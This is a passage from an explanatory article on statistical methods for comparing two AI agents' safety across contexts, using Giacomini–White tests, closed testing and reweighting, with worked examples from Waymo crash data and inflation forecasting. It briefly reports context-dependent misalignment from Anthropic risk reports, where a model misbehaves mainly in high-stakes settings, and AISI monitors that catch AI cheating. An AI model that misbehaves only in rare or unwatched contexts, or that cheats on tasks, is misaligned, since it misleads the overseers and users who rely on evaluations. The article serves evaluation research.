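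With absolute error, the noise does not cancel. In one simulation, noise with half the variance of the outcome shifted the expected difference from zero to 0.005, about half a percent of the average loss. The shift was so small that Hoga and Dimitriadis used series of 5,000 to 20,000 forecasts to make the false alarms visible. The false-alarm rate rose with the length of the series because more data gave a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

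A distortion of that size would hardly matter in a test of 120 episodes, but AI judges can make much larger errors. The reassuring result for squared error holds only if nobody can predict the average error from the context, and a judge that reads Hindi badly breaks this condition. Like the judge of systems E and F earlier, it may wrongly flag one system's safe replies more often than the other's. The evaluator could then report a safety gap in Hindi that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

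Evaluators therefore have to check a judge against human labels separately for each system in each context. Partial knowledge of the judge's errors is not enough to compare systems. AISI treats the cheating rates from one of its automated monitors as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. This is sensible for reporting one system's rate, but two lower bounds do not bound the difference between two systems' rates.

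### How the mix of contexts decides the average

If a share π of deployed tasks is time-pressured, the expected failure rates in the office example, in percent, are 3.3 + 13.3π for A and 15 − 10π for B. The rates are equal at π = 0.5, so A is safer overall when fewer than half of the tasks are time-pressured.

To estimate the average difference in deployment, the evaluator weights the mean loss difference *d̄*_c in each context *c* by that context's share of deployed tasks, *w*_c:

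reweighted difference = Σ *w*_c *d̄*_c, with variance Σ *w*_c² *s*_c² / *n*_c.

Here *s*_c² is the variance of the loss differences within the context and *n*_c is the number of test episodes. For A and B, *s*_c² is 0.136 in both contexts.

| Time-pressured share | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7% | 14.0% | −9.3 | −17.8 to −0.9 |
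| 30% | 7.3% | 12.0% | −4.7 | −11.8 to 2.5 |
| 50% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 | −6.6 to 6.6 |
| 90% | 15.3% | 6.0% | 9.3 | 0.9 to 17.8 |

The same 120 episodes that showed no difference between A and B show a significant advantage for A in an office where one task in ten is time-pressured. However, the share of time-pressured tasks at which the two systems perform equally well is only an estimate. A's advantage is significant only when less than about 15% of tasks are time-pressured, and B's only when more than about 85% are.

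Reweighting costs precision, because it relies heavily on some episodes and nearly ignores others. If the loss differences vary equally in every context, and *p*_c is a context's share of the test, the variance grows by a factor of

Σ *w*_c² / *p*_c

compared with a test of the same size that has the deployment mix. At a time-pressured share of 10%, the factor is 0.81/0.5 + 0.01/0.5 = 1.64, so the 120 episodes are worth about 73. The factor is much worse when the test neglects a common context. If 5% of test episodes but half of deployed tasks were time-pressured, it would be about 5.3.

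A test designed to estimate the overall average measures performance in rare conditions poorly. For example, an evaluator who knows the deployment mix in advance could run 108 routine episodes and 12 time-pressured ones. That would reduce the standard error of the average from 4.3 to 3.4 points, but raise the standard error within the time-pressured context from 4.8 to 10.7 points.

With two contexts, estimating the time-pressured share from *m* logged tasks also adds approximately (*d̄*₁ − *d̄*₂)² × π(1 − π)/*m* to the variance. For 200 tasks and a share of 10%, this raises the standard error only from 4.32 to 4.35 points. A change in the mix after release is a bigger worry, since people may give an agent more urgent work once they trust it. Reweighting also assumes that test episodes within a context resemble deployed tasks in that context, so it cannot correct for invented deadlines that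 are unlike real ones.

### Waymo on streets and freeways

Comparisons of driverless cars use far more data. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million miles through June 2026 and reports 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries.

Waymo compares its cars with a human benchmark based on police-reported crashes and human mileage in the counties where it operates. The national crash rate would be an unfair benchmark because crashes are more common in dense cities. Waymo leaves out freeways so that the human figures cover the same types of road, then weights each small area by the miles its cars drove there. This gives an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed if they had driven Waymo's miles.

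| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The bottom row applies the reweighting formula. Multiplying each area's benchmark by Waymo's miles there gives about 1,024 expected crashes, or 3.77 per million miles. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected crashes. If Waymo operated only in Phoenix and Los Angeles, with the same record in each city, its headline figure would be about 68%.

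Waymo's comparison with human drivers still has some mismatches. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also uses a national estimate that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, and the confidence intervals do not include the uncertainty in that estimate. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

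The missing road type, freeways, matters more. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

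The 82% covers surface streets and counts only crashes with injuries, so the ban does not contradict it. A car that drives into a work zone without injuring anyone does not add to that count, even if the act was dangerous. The incidents also do not establish that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers on freeways, since that would require freeway mileage and the rate at which human drivers enter closures. The department acted on a repeated failure that could have severe consequences, which is a reasonable basis for a restriction even without that comparison.

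The failures occurred in closures, but the restriction covers whole freeways. Road type is the more practical context for a rule because every map shows it, whereas a closure can appear overnight.

### Misbehavior in rare contexts

Anthropic's risk reports apply a similar distinction to AI models. A *coherently* misaligned model would pursue harmful goals across situations, while *context-dependent* misalignment appears only in some. A heading in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes the finding as "limited context-dependent misalignment". The August report assesses misalignment in one broad context, high-stakes settings. Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from very low to low, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report.

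An average over ordinary use would reveal little about such settings. Suppose one task in 10,000 is high-stakes, and a model misbehaves in 20% of those tasks but only 0.1% of the others. Its overall rate is 0.102%, barely above the rate for the other tasks alone, and a random sample of 120 tasks has about a 1% chance of including even one high-stakes task. The evaluator has to deliberately run many high-stakes episodes, report them separately, and weight contexts by their frequency in deployment only when calculating the average. This works only for contexts that someone thought to label. If a model misbehaves only when two unremarkable conditions coincide, sorting episodes by each condition separately may show almost no effect.

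## Testing whether context predicts which system does better

Agents A and B tie at 12 failures each, but A had seven fewer failures than B in the routine episodes and seven more under time pressure. When two systems tie overall, a lead for one in some of the episodes means an equal lead for the other in the rest. The evaluator has to find out whether gaps as large as seven would be unusual if the agents were equally safe in each context.

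### The Giacomini–White test

Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, separate two questions about a pair of forecasters. One is which of them was more accurate on average, which the Diebold–Mariano test addresses. The other is whether anyone could predict, from what they know today, which will be more accurate at a future date. If nobody could, then

E(*d*ₜ | everything known before *t*) = 0 for every *t*.

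This is equal conditional performance in its strictest form. No evaluator can check it against everything known, so the test uses a *test function*, a short list of variables that might predict the loss difference. The working-paper version, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003), sets out the calculation for forecasts made one period ahead:

1. Choose the test function *h*ₜ, a list of *q* numbers that the evaluator knows before episode *t*.
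2. Multiply each loss difference by it to get *Z*ₜ = *h*ₜ*d*ₜ, which is also a list of *q* numbers.
3. Average these products over the *n* episodes to get *Z̄*.
4. Estimate their variances and covariances with the matrix Ω̂ = (1/*n*) Σ *Z*ₜ*Z*ₜ′, where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row.
5. Compute the quadratic statistic *T* = *n* *Z̄*′ Ω̂⁻¹ *Z̄*.
6. Compare *T* with the chi-square distribution with *q* degrees of freedom. The 5% threshold is 3.84 for one variable and 5.99 for two.

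The second step works because, under the hypothesis, the expected loss difference is zero whatever the evaluator knew beforehand, so using that knowledge to give some episodes more weight leaves the expected average at zero. But if A tends to do worse when *h* is large, the products will average more than zero. *T* measures the squared distance of the averages from zero, in units of their standard errors and adjusted for correlation between them.

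If the test function is the constant 1, the test is whether the two systems perform equally well on average. With 0-or-1 losses, *T* is the squared difference between the two discordant counts, divided by their sum. This is the large-sample version of McNemar's test.

### The result for agents A and B

For the two agents, the test function can consist of two indicators, one for routine episodes and one for time-pressured episodes. Each indicator is 1 in episodes of its type and 0 otherwise.

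| Context | Only A fails | Only B fails | Sum of *Z* | Sum of *Z*² | Contribution to *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 | 8 | −7 | 9 | 49/9 |
| Time-pressured | 8 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 49/9 |

No episode belongs to both contexts, so the covariance terms in Ω̂ are zero and the contributions simply add up:

*T* = 49/9 + 49/9 = 98/9 ≈ 10.9.

This is well above the threshold of 5.99, and the p-value is about 0.004. The evaluator would get the same *T* from a constant and a single indicator for time pressure, because these carry the same information as the two indicators.

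The chi-square distribution is a large-sample approximation, and 18 discordant pairs is a small sample. If the episodes are independent, the evaluator can compute an exact p-value using the coin-toss reasoning behind the exact McNemar test. The evaluator flips the signs of the 18 nonzero loss differences in every possible way, which gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, and counts those in which *T* is at least 98/9. There are 688, so the exact p-value is 688/262,144, or 0.0026. *T* is that large only when the discordant pairs split at least 8 to 1 in both contexts, or 9 to 0 in one and at least 7 to 2 in the other.

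The same enumeration shows that the chi-square test at the 5% level has a true false-alarm rate of 4.2% with nine discordant pairs in each context, so the approximation did not inflate false alarms here.

A significant *T* does not show which context the systems differ in, as Bauer and Kazak (2025) point out in *Conditional Method Confidence Set* for a test with two economic states. It also doesn't establish that context matters, because *T* would still have been 98/9 if A had had seven fewer failures than B in both contexts. In this case A and B tied overall, so there is no sign of a uniform advantage, and the result has to come from the contrast between the contexts.

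### Choosing the test function

A non-significant result applies only to the variables in the test function. Suppose the evaluator had sorted the 120 episodes by language instead, and each language had the same mix of routine and time-pressured episodes. The opposite advantages would have cancelled within every language, and *T* would probably have been small. Giacomini and White accept this limitation because choosing the variables lets the evaluator direct the test's power at the differences that matter most. For economic forecasts, they suggest variables that indicate booms and recessions, or which forecaster has done better recently.

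How a variable enters the test function also matters. If A is safer in the first and last few turns of a conversation and B is safer in the middle, a test using only the turn number may miss this pattern, but one with separate indicators for early, middle and late turns would detect it. If A does worse only on urgent requests in Hindi, the evaluator needs an indicator for that combination to detect the full effect.

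Zhu and Timmermann give an extreme example of a badly chosen variable. One forecaster predicts that a series will keep its latest value, and the other always predicts zero. The expected difference between their squared errors is proportional to the square of the latest value, so it doesn't depend on whether that value is positive or negative. If the test function is half the latest value and the shocks are symmetric, the positive and negative values cancel and the test has no power, although a test using a constant would have detected the difference.

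Each variable included raises the threshold, so including every variable that could matter may not be safest. The table assumes that only one variable is predictive. The last column compares the numbers of episodes needed for 80% power.

| Variables in the test function | 5% threshold for *T* | Episodes needed, relative to one variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 11.07 | 1.63 |
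| 10 | 18.31 | 2.07 |

The test is more limited when failures are rare. With 0-or-1 losses, a context with *D* discordant pairs can contribute at most *D*²/*D* = *D* to *T*, so *T* can never exceed the total number of discordant pairs. Agents A and B have 18, so a test with ten variables could not be significant at the 5% level however strongly context affected them. With indicators for eight languages, the threshold is 15.5, which A and B could reach only if the discordant pairs were unanimous within nearly every language. The chi-square approximation is also poor with two or three pairs per context, so the evaluator should flip signs instead.

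The evaluator has to choose the variables before looking at the results. If two systems are equally safe in every context, someone who tries ten unrelated variables one at a time has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" context. Flipping signs doesn't correct for this, because the test assumes the contexts were chosen in advance. If the evaluator of A and B had thought of time pressure only after reading the transcripts of the 18 discordant episodes, the p-value of 0.0026 would be far too small. The finding would still be a good reason to test time pressure on new episodes.

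*T* can be computed with regression software, but the choice of regression matters. Giacomini and White show that *T* equals *n* times the *R*² from a regression of the number 1 on the products *Z*ₜ, without an intercept and with *R*² measured around zero. Regressing the loss difference on the test function looks more natural, but it is a valid substitute only if the loss difference is equally variable whatever the evaluator knew beforehand. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) found that ignoring changes in variability gave false-alarm rates of 16 to 19% instead of 5%, even with 1,000 forecasts. In AI evaluations, loss differences usually vary more in contexts with many failures than in those with few, so the first regression is the better choice.

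### Why forecasts made further ahead need a correction

The matrix Ω̂ leaves out any covariance between periods, which the hypothesis justifies for forecasts made one period ahead. By the time a forecaster predicts inflation for March, the February loss difference is known. If it helped predict the March loss difference, somebody could use it to tell which forecaster would do better, and the hypothesis would be false. Under the hypothesis, *Z*ₜ is therefore a *martingale difference sequence*, which makes it uncorrelated with all its own past values.

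The argument fails for longer horizons because forecasters must make the next forecast before anyone knows how accurate the last one was. The hypothesis therefore allows the loss differences of overlapping forecasts to be correlated. For forecasts made τ periods ahead, Giacomini and White add weighted covariances up to τ − 1 periods apart, much as the Diebold–Mariano test does. An AI evaluation has the same problem if harm is discovered late, for example if somebody checks an agent's changes to a database a week later, after the agent has started other tasks.

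This correction works badly in short series. McCracken's simulations used a constant and the latest known loss difference as the test function. With 25 forecasts made one period ahead, the test gave a false alarm 11% of the time, against a nominal rate of 5%. The false alarm rate fell to 7 or 8% with 75 forecasts and to 5% with 1,000. For forecasts made 12 periods ahead, the rate was 37 to 41% with 25 forecasts and still 8 or 9% with 1,000.

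Chen and Lai avoid estimating the covariances by extending the self-normalised test to several variables. They replace Ω̂ with a matrix built from running totals:

*R*ₖ = (*Z*₁ − *Z̄*) + … + (*Z*ₖ − *Z̄*) and *U* = (1/*n*²) Σ *R*ₖ*R*ₖ′.

The statistic is *n* *Z̄*′ *U*⁻¹ *Z̄*. As in the version for a single mean, the effect of serial dependence cancels in long series. The 5% thresholds are about 103 for two variables and 177 for three.

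To measure false alarms, Chen and Lai generated 5,000 artificial series for each combination of settings, with loss differences that the context variable could not predict. In one design, the context variable changed slowly, with a persistence of up to 0.8 from one period to the next. In the other, it was an indicator that switched on or off at random each period. They compared their test with the standard conditional test, whose correction used default software settings. Both tests included a constant.

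| Context variable | Periods ahead | Observations | Standard test | Self-normalised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-moving, persistence 0.8 | 2 | 50 | 16.3% | 5.8% |
| Slow-moving, persistence 0.8 | 2 | 400 | 11.6% | 5.0% |
| Slow-moving, persistence 0.8 | 3 | 50 | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| Random indicator, on half the time | 2 | 50 | 9.8% | 5.7% |
| Random indicator, on half the time | 3 | 50 | 13.0% | 6.4% |

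The self-normalised test's false alarm rate stays close to 5% throughout. In the first row, the standard test's rate is more than three times the intended rate, and using eight times as much data removes less than half of the excess. Chen and Lai write that the problem grows with the forecast horizon, but their results support this only for the random indicator. With the slow-moving variable, the rate was lower at three periods ahead than at two.

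The random indicator is closer to an AI evaluation in which routine and time-pressured episodes come in random order. The new test's advantage is smaller with this indicator, but still worth having. We can't easily judge how much power the new test gives up, because Chen and Lai don't compare the tests at equal false-alarm rates. They report that the standard test sometimes detects real differences more often, and attribute part of this to its excess false alarms.

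Their thresholds also assume that every component of *Z*ₜ keeps varying at a steady rate. If an evaluator ran all the routine episodes first, the routine component would be zero throughout the second half of the series, and the thresholds would not apply. The evaluator can avoid this by mixing the two kinds of episode.

An evaluator who cares only about context can misread even the one-step test. The test needs no correction because its hypothesis takes into account everything known beforehand, including earlier results. The weaker hypothesis that A and B are equally safe in each context allows dependence between episodes.

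Suppose the 120 episodes came from 12 scenario families, six in each context. In each context, the eight failures by the less safe agent alone fall in three families (three, three and two), and the other agent's single failure falls in a fourth. If we sum the loss differences within each family before squaring them, as for a clustered standard error, we get 3² + 3² + 2² + 1² = 23 in each context instead of 9, so *T* falls to 98/23, or 4.3, and the p-value rises to 0.12. Flipping the signs of whole families gives an exact p-value of 24/256, or 0.09. With either p-value, the same 24 failures are no longer significant evidence that context matters.

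### The objection that the hypothesis is almost never true

Zhu and Timmermann object to the hypothesis itself. If *y* is the outcome and the two forecasts are *f*₁ and *f*₂, the difference between the squared errors is

(*y* − *f*₁)² − (*y* − *f*₂)² = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ − 2*y*)(*f*₁ − *f*₂).

Both forecasts are known in advance, so only *y* is uncertain. If the forecasts differ, the expected value of this expression is zero only if the expected value of *y*, given everything known, is (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2. When one forecaster predicts inflation of 2% and another predicts 3%, they have equal conditional performance only if the best possible forecast is exactly 2.5%. The midpoint has to be the best possible forecast every month, whatever the two forecasters predict.

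Giacomini and White had stated this midpoint condition in their working paper and used it to generate artificial data. Zhu and Timmermann ask when it could hold in practice. Economists usually estimate a forecasting model from a limited stretch of recent data, and the estimates contain errors. The midpoint between two forecasts moves with these errors, and there is no reason for the economy to move with it. If inflation also depends on events from before that stretch, two forecasts that ignore them cannot have the right midpoint every month.

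In June 2020 Zhu and Timmermann concluded that the hypothesis could not be true for models with estimated parameters. In a later version of the paper, they say that it fails in many situations and give examples in which it holds, such as two forecasters who always err by the same amount in opposite directions. McCracken also found cases in which it holds with an estimated parameter, but they required a very odd economy. In one, the expected outcome is always half the average of the last few outcomes, and one forecaster predicts that average while the other predicts zero.

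McCracken illustrates the oddity with three banks. If Morgan Stanley's inflation forecasts had the same conditional performance as both J.P. Morgan's and Goldman Sachs's, then J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs would have to publish identical forecasts. However, three banks can easily be equally accurate on average without publishing identical forecasts.

Zhu and Timmermann also found in simulations that the test can give frequent false alarms. One forecaster predicted the average of the last few outcomes and the other always predicted zero, with the true mean set so that their expected losses were equal. The test used a constant test function and the one-step variance without a correction. With 100 forecasts, an average over three outcomes and skewed shocks, it gave a false alarm 26% of the time. With the most skewed shocks, the rate was 53%, and it was still 42% with 20,000 forecasts.

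The main reason is that an extreme outcome stays in the three-period average for three forecasts, so successive loss differences depend on one another. These simulations concern equal *average* performance, and the one-step variance is not justified for testing that when losses are dependent. They are not evidence that the conditional test gives false alarms when its own hypothesis is true. McCracken (2019), in an earlier paper also titled *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, had likewise questioned whether the version for average losses is valid. Giacomini and White allow a correction for serial dependence, as Zhu and Timmermann's later version acknowledges. But the Diebold–Mariano test, which includes such a correction, also gave many false alarms on these skewed data, so dependence is only part of the cause.

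### How much of the objection applies to AI systems

Giacomini and White's definition lets an evaluator condition on only part of what is known, which is usually more useful for AI systems. For agents A and B, the hypothesis is that the two kinds of discordant pair (only A fails, or only B fails) are equally likely within each context. This can be true even if A is more likely to fail in one routine episode and B in another. It also avoids McCracken's contradiction, because three agents can have the same failure rate in every context without behaving identically.

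It is still unlikely that two different agents have exactly the same failure rate in any context. In a small evaluation this hardly matters. Suppose A were half a percentage point safer than B in routine episodes and half a point less safe under time pressure. With the same share of discordant pairs as before, detecting this 80% of the time would take about 58,000 episodes. With 120 episodes, a significant result would be barely more likely than if the agents were equal. But in a very large evaluation, a significant result may reflect a difference too small to affect anyone's choice of agent, so the evaluator also has to look at the size of the gaps.

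With less conditioning, the one-step variance is valid only if the episodes are independent. If they are dependent, the evaluator needs the grouped calculation above or, in a single long run, the multistep version, the self-normalised version or a block *t*-test on each product.

Another difference is that an evaluator normally tests a frozen AI system. Nobody re-estimates its parameters between episodes, so the estimation errors that make successive economic forecasts depend on one another are absent. This answers much of the complaint about false alarms, but only if the system keeps no memory between tasks and isn't updated during the evaluation. Rare, very large losses still make a chi-square threshold unreliable, even when episodes are independent.

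The strictest hypothesis, that two systems perform equally well conditional on full information, can also be false when both systems are frozen and learn nothing during the test. Suppose they give different answers to a yes-or-no question. One of them is right, so anyone who knew the correct answer could predict which would do better. The hypothesis therefore fails whenever the systems disagree.

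McCracken finds that the test often fails to detect that the hypothesis is false, which is a weakness if the hypothesis is nearly always false. In most of the simulations in which forecasters used a different amount of past data from what the hypothesis required, the test with 175 or fewer forecasts detected this less than a quarter of the time. Those departures from the hypothesis were fairly subtle compared with the gap between A and B. But detecting opposite gaps of five points, which many customers would care about, with 80% power would still take about 580 episodes.

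Zhu and Timmermann show with real data how much a non-significant result can miss. They compared two forecasts of monthly US inflation, one based on a constant mean and the other on the previous four months, using data from 1947 to 2022. Their test function was the latest error of the average of the two forecasts. The conditional test gave a statistic of 1.45, below the threshold of 1.96. They then tested the midpoint condition directly, by checking whether the same variable predicted the next error of the average forecast. This tests the same hypothesis under squared loss, but the statistic was 4.56. For growth in US output, the two statistics were 0.24 and 2.27.

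An evaluator could use this second test to compare AI systems that forecast the same number, such as next month's inflation. There is no equivalent test for unsafe acts, because there is no midpoint between deleting a file and not deleting it.

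## Identifying the contexts in which each system wins

The exact joint test on agents A and B gave a p-value of 0.0026, which is strong evidence that they are not equally safe in both contexts. But one context alone can make a joint test significant. If all nine discordant pairs under time pressure had gone against A and the nine routine ones had split five to four, *T* would be 81/9 + 1/9 = 9.1, well above the threshold of 5.99, even though the routine split was as even as possible. Someone choosing an agent for routine work therefore needs each context tested separately.

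### Choosing by predicted loss

Giacomini and White suggest a decision rule to follow a significant joint test. The evaluator regresses the loss difference on the test function, then uses the coefficients α̂ to predict the loss difference for a new task from its context *h*:

choose B if *h*′α̂ > *c*, and A otherwise.

Here *h*′α̂ is the sum of each context variable times its coefficient, and *c* is a threshold that the evaluator sets. With one indicator per context, the prediction is the mean loss difference in that context. With *c* = 0, the rule picks A for routine episodes, where the difference is −7/60, and B for time-pressured ones, where it is +7/60. With a context variable such as turn number, the prediction changes gradually. If it were −0.06 + 0.01 × turn, the rule would pick A up to turn 6 and B from turn 7. Setting *c* above zero makes A the default, which is sensible if running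 a second agent is costly.

Bauer and Kazak object that this rule can choose a system on weak evidence. The predicted difference is almost never exactly zero, so the rule nearly always picks a system, even in a context where the data cannot separate the two. They simulated 10,000 series of 500 losses for two forecasting methods in two equally common states. In the simulations below, method 1's expected loss was 0.6 lower than method 2's in state 1, and method 2's advantage in state 2 was at most 0.6.

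| Method 2's advantage in state 2 | Joint test significant | Rule wrongly drops method 2 in state 2 | Separate test in state 2 significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99.2% | 39.7% | 5.9% |
| 0.15 | 99.4% | 12.0% | 21.5% |
| 0.30 | 99.8% | 0.9% | 65.4% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 0.0% | 99.7% |

In the top row, the large difference in state 1 makes the joint test significant almost every time, and the rule then picks the wrong method for state 2 in 40% of runs.

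How much this matters depends on what the evaluator does with the result. A wrong choice in the top row adds only 0.03 to the loss per forecast, so these mistakes add about 0.012 on average. If someone has to pick a method for state 2, the one with the lower observed loss is still the better choice. But an evaluator who published the choice as a finding that method 1 is better in state 2 would be wrong 40% of the time. Stronger evidence is also worth demanding if switching is expensive, or if the default system has a long safety record that its rival lacks.

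Either the separate tests or the joint test can be more powerful, depending on how the methods differ across states. When method 1 was better by 0.3 in state 1 and the methods were equal in state 2, a separate test in state 1 detected the difference 66% of the time and the joint test 55%. In a case resembling agents A and B, where each method was better by 0.3 in a different state, the joint test was significant 86% of the time and each separate test 66%.

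### Testing each context separately

In each context, the nine discordant pairs split eight to one. The exact McNemar test gives

*p* = 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹ = 20/512 = 0.039.

Both results are significant on their own, but running two tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If the agents were equally safe in both contexts, at least one test would be significant 7.7% of the time. The *Bonferroni correction* brings this risk below 5% by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. Here it raises both p-values to 0.078, so neither result is still significant, even though the joint p-value is 0.0026.

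Bauer and Kazak point to an alternative called *closed testing*, which dates from 1976. The evaluator reports a difference in a context only if the test for that context and every joint test that includes it are significant. With two contexts, the adjusted p-value for each context is the larger of the p-values from its own test and the joint test.

| Method | Routine | Time-pressured | Differences reported at the 5% level |
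|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.039 | 0.039 | Both |
| Bonferroni | 0.078 | 0.078 | Neither |
| Closed testing | 0.039 | 0.039 | Both |

Closed testing keeps the chance of a false claim to at most 5% without the correction. If the agents are equally safe in both contexts, any claim of a difference is false. Making one requires a significant joint test, which happens at most 5% of the time. If they are equally safe only in routine episodes, the only possible false claim is that they differ there. That claim requires a significant routine test, which also happens at most 5% of the time. The same holds for any number of contexts, because a false claim requires a significant result from the joint test covering exactly the contexts where the agents are equally safe.

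Closed testing does better than Bonferroni here because the joint test combines moderate evidence from two contexts, but it can do worse when the evidence comes from only one. Suppose ten routine pairs had split nine to one and ten time-pressured pairs five to five. The Bonferroni-adjusted p-value for the routine episodes would be 0.043, which is significant at the 0.05 level. The exact joint p-value would be 0.0502, so the same result would not be significant under closed testing. The evaluator therefore has to choose the method before seeing the results. The number of tests in closed testing also grows quickly, from three for two contexts to seven for three and 255 for eight, although a computer can handle that many.

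The evaluator needs no correction if they planned to report only the combined claim that A is safer in routine episodes *and* B is safer under time pressure, and they report it only when both tests are significant. If the combined claim is false, at least one half is false, and the test of that half is significant at most 5% of the time.

All these p-values are valid only if the episodes are independent. If the episodes came from the 12 scenario families described earlier, flipping the signs of whole families would give a p-value of 0.25 in each context, so neither finding would be statistically significant, even without a correction.

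### A confidence set for each context

With many systems, testing every pair in every context would take a great many tests. Bauer and Kazak's *conditional method confidence set* instead narrows the list of systems separately in each context. It applies an existing method for average losses, the model confidence set, to the losses from one context at a time:

1. Select the losses from one context.
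2. For each system, subtract the average loss of all the systems still on the list from its own mean loss, and divide by the standard error.
3. Compare the largest result with a threshold, which comes from resampling the losses in blocks to allow for serial dependence.
4. If the result is above the threshold, drop that system and return to step 2. Otherwise stop and report the systems that remain.

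In large samples, the final list has at least a 95% chance of containing all the systems that are truly best in that context. A long list means that the data cannot separate the systems, and reporting it is more honest than naming a winner. With only two systems, the method amounts to one test per context. Under the exact tests above, the list would contain only A for routine episodes and only B for time-pressured ones.

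Bauer and Kazak tested the method on ten simulated forecasters that were equally good on average but ranked in opposite orders in two states. The ordinary model confidence set rarely dropped any of them. The conditional version dropped more of them as the differences grew and as the series lengthened from 150 to 1,000 forecasts. The theory assumes the ranking within each state stays the same over time.

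Bauer and Kazak apply their method mainly to banking, where regulators require banks to forecast *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, and to check the forecasts against periods of stress. For each type of risk, such as exchange rates or commodity prices, the stress period is the 252 trading days on which the relevant measure was most severe. Bauer and Kazak compared 20 forecasting models on 30 large-company stocks, using data from 2000 to 2014 to choose models and data from 2015 to 2019 to evaluate the combined forecasts. The models chosen varied widely between stocks and types of stress, but the method consistently dropped those based on extreme value theory, which made very cautious forecasts.

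They compared their method with a 2024 test by Borup and colleagues that extends the Giacomini–White test to several forecasters at once. The 2024 test multiplies the loss differences between a baseline model and each of the others by every context variable, then tests all the products together, so 20 models and two context variables give 38 products. In the banking data, it often failed to drop the most cautious models, partly because a short stress period contributes little to a test on the whole sample. Its results also depended on how many lags the variance estimate included.

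Bauer and Kazak conclude that the rival method overestimates risk and would make banks hold too much in reserve. The evidence for this is indirect, because they compare average forecasts and the models behind them rather than forecast errors, and a more cautious forecast is not necessarily worse. They also used only 100 bootstrap samples, so a model with a p-value near 0.05 could have been kept or dropped by chance.

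The conditional method confidence set limits the chance of error to 5% *within each context*. This is enough for a bank that only needs a forecast for the current state, but not for a report that names the best chatbots in eight languages. If the languages are independent, the chance of wrongly dropping a best system in at least one of them could be as high as 34%. Running each language's test at the 0.6% level would lower that chance to about 5%, but the lists would be longer.

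### Contexts that vary continuously

Some contexts have no natural categories. Time pressure, for example, can range from a deadline in five minutes to one next month, and splitting the episodes at an hour would treat 59 and 61 minutes as different contexts. *Conditional Superior Predictive Ability* (Li, Liao and Quaedvlieg, 2020; final version 2022) tests whether a chosen benchmark does at least as well as its rivals at every value of such a variable.

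They fit a smooth curve *ĝ*(*x*) to each rival's loss minus the benchmark's loss, where *x* is the context. The curve is above zero where the benchmark is better. They then compute an upper confidence bound for its lowest point,

minimum over *x* of [*ĝ*(*x*) + *k* × standard error at *x*],

and take the minimum over all the rivals. If the bound is below zero, some rival beats the benchmark somewhere, and the part of the curve responsible shows where. The multiplier *k* comes from simulation and allows for looking at many values of *x* at once.

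In an application to monthly US inflation, four machine-learning methods had almost the same average accuracy, but the conditional test found differences between them. Bagging, one of the four, did extremely poorly at the extremes of several context variables, including a measure of economic uncertainty. In another application, to stock-market volatility, the forecasting model that was generally best on average was less accurate than a very simple one in certain conditions.

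An evaluator can look for systems that are superior everywhere by repeating the test with each system as the benchmark. Li and colleagues acknowledge that there may be none. If the observed pattern is real, neither agent A nor agent B is superior everywhere, since each loses in one context. This is useful to know when picking a single agent, because either choice means accepting worse performance in one context. But it doesn't help decide which agent should handle a given task, and a small test may not rule out any system.

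The method also needs more data than most agent evaluations provide. In simulations with 250 observations and strong serial dependence, a standard variance estimate gave false alarms up to 8.4% of the time instead of 5%, although a better estimate fixed this. Eighteen discordant pairs are far too few to fit a flexible curve. Bauer and Kazak add that the method cannot use yes-or-no contexts, because it assumes that expected losses change smoothly.

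### When switching is worthwhile

Even a real difference between contexts may not justify using two systems. *Conditional Rotation Between Forecasting Models* (Zhu and Timmermann, 2021) studies a strategy that repeatedly re-estimates the decision rule and uses whichever forecast has the lower predicted loss. The paper finds that switching helps when neither forecast is too dominant and the context variable predicts well which will do better. In one set of simulations, switching reduced the squared error by up to 13.5% compared with always using the larger of two models. With a poor context variable, it could increase the error by about 2%, because the rule sometimes switched for no good reason.

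Zhu and Timmermann's results on real data were mixed. They used a measure of unemployment to switch between the US Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Measured against revised inflation figures, switching had a squared error 10 to 15% lower than either forecast alone one quarter ahead. Against earlier official figures, it was only about as accurate as the Federal Reserve's forecasts, though clearly more accurate than the survey. For stock returns, they tried 17 forecasting variables, and switching with the same unemployment measure beat a simple historical average for only three of them.

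The gain also depends on how often each context occurs. In an office where one task in ten is urgent, the observed rates imply that using A for everything would give a failure rate of 4.7%, and using B for the urgent tasks would reduce it to 3.5%. Running and monitoring a second agent may not be worth a reduction of 1.2 percentage points, unless failures on urgent tasks are especially harmful.

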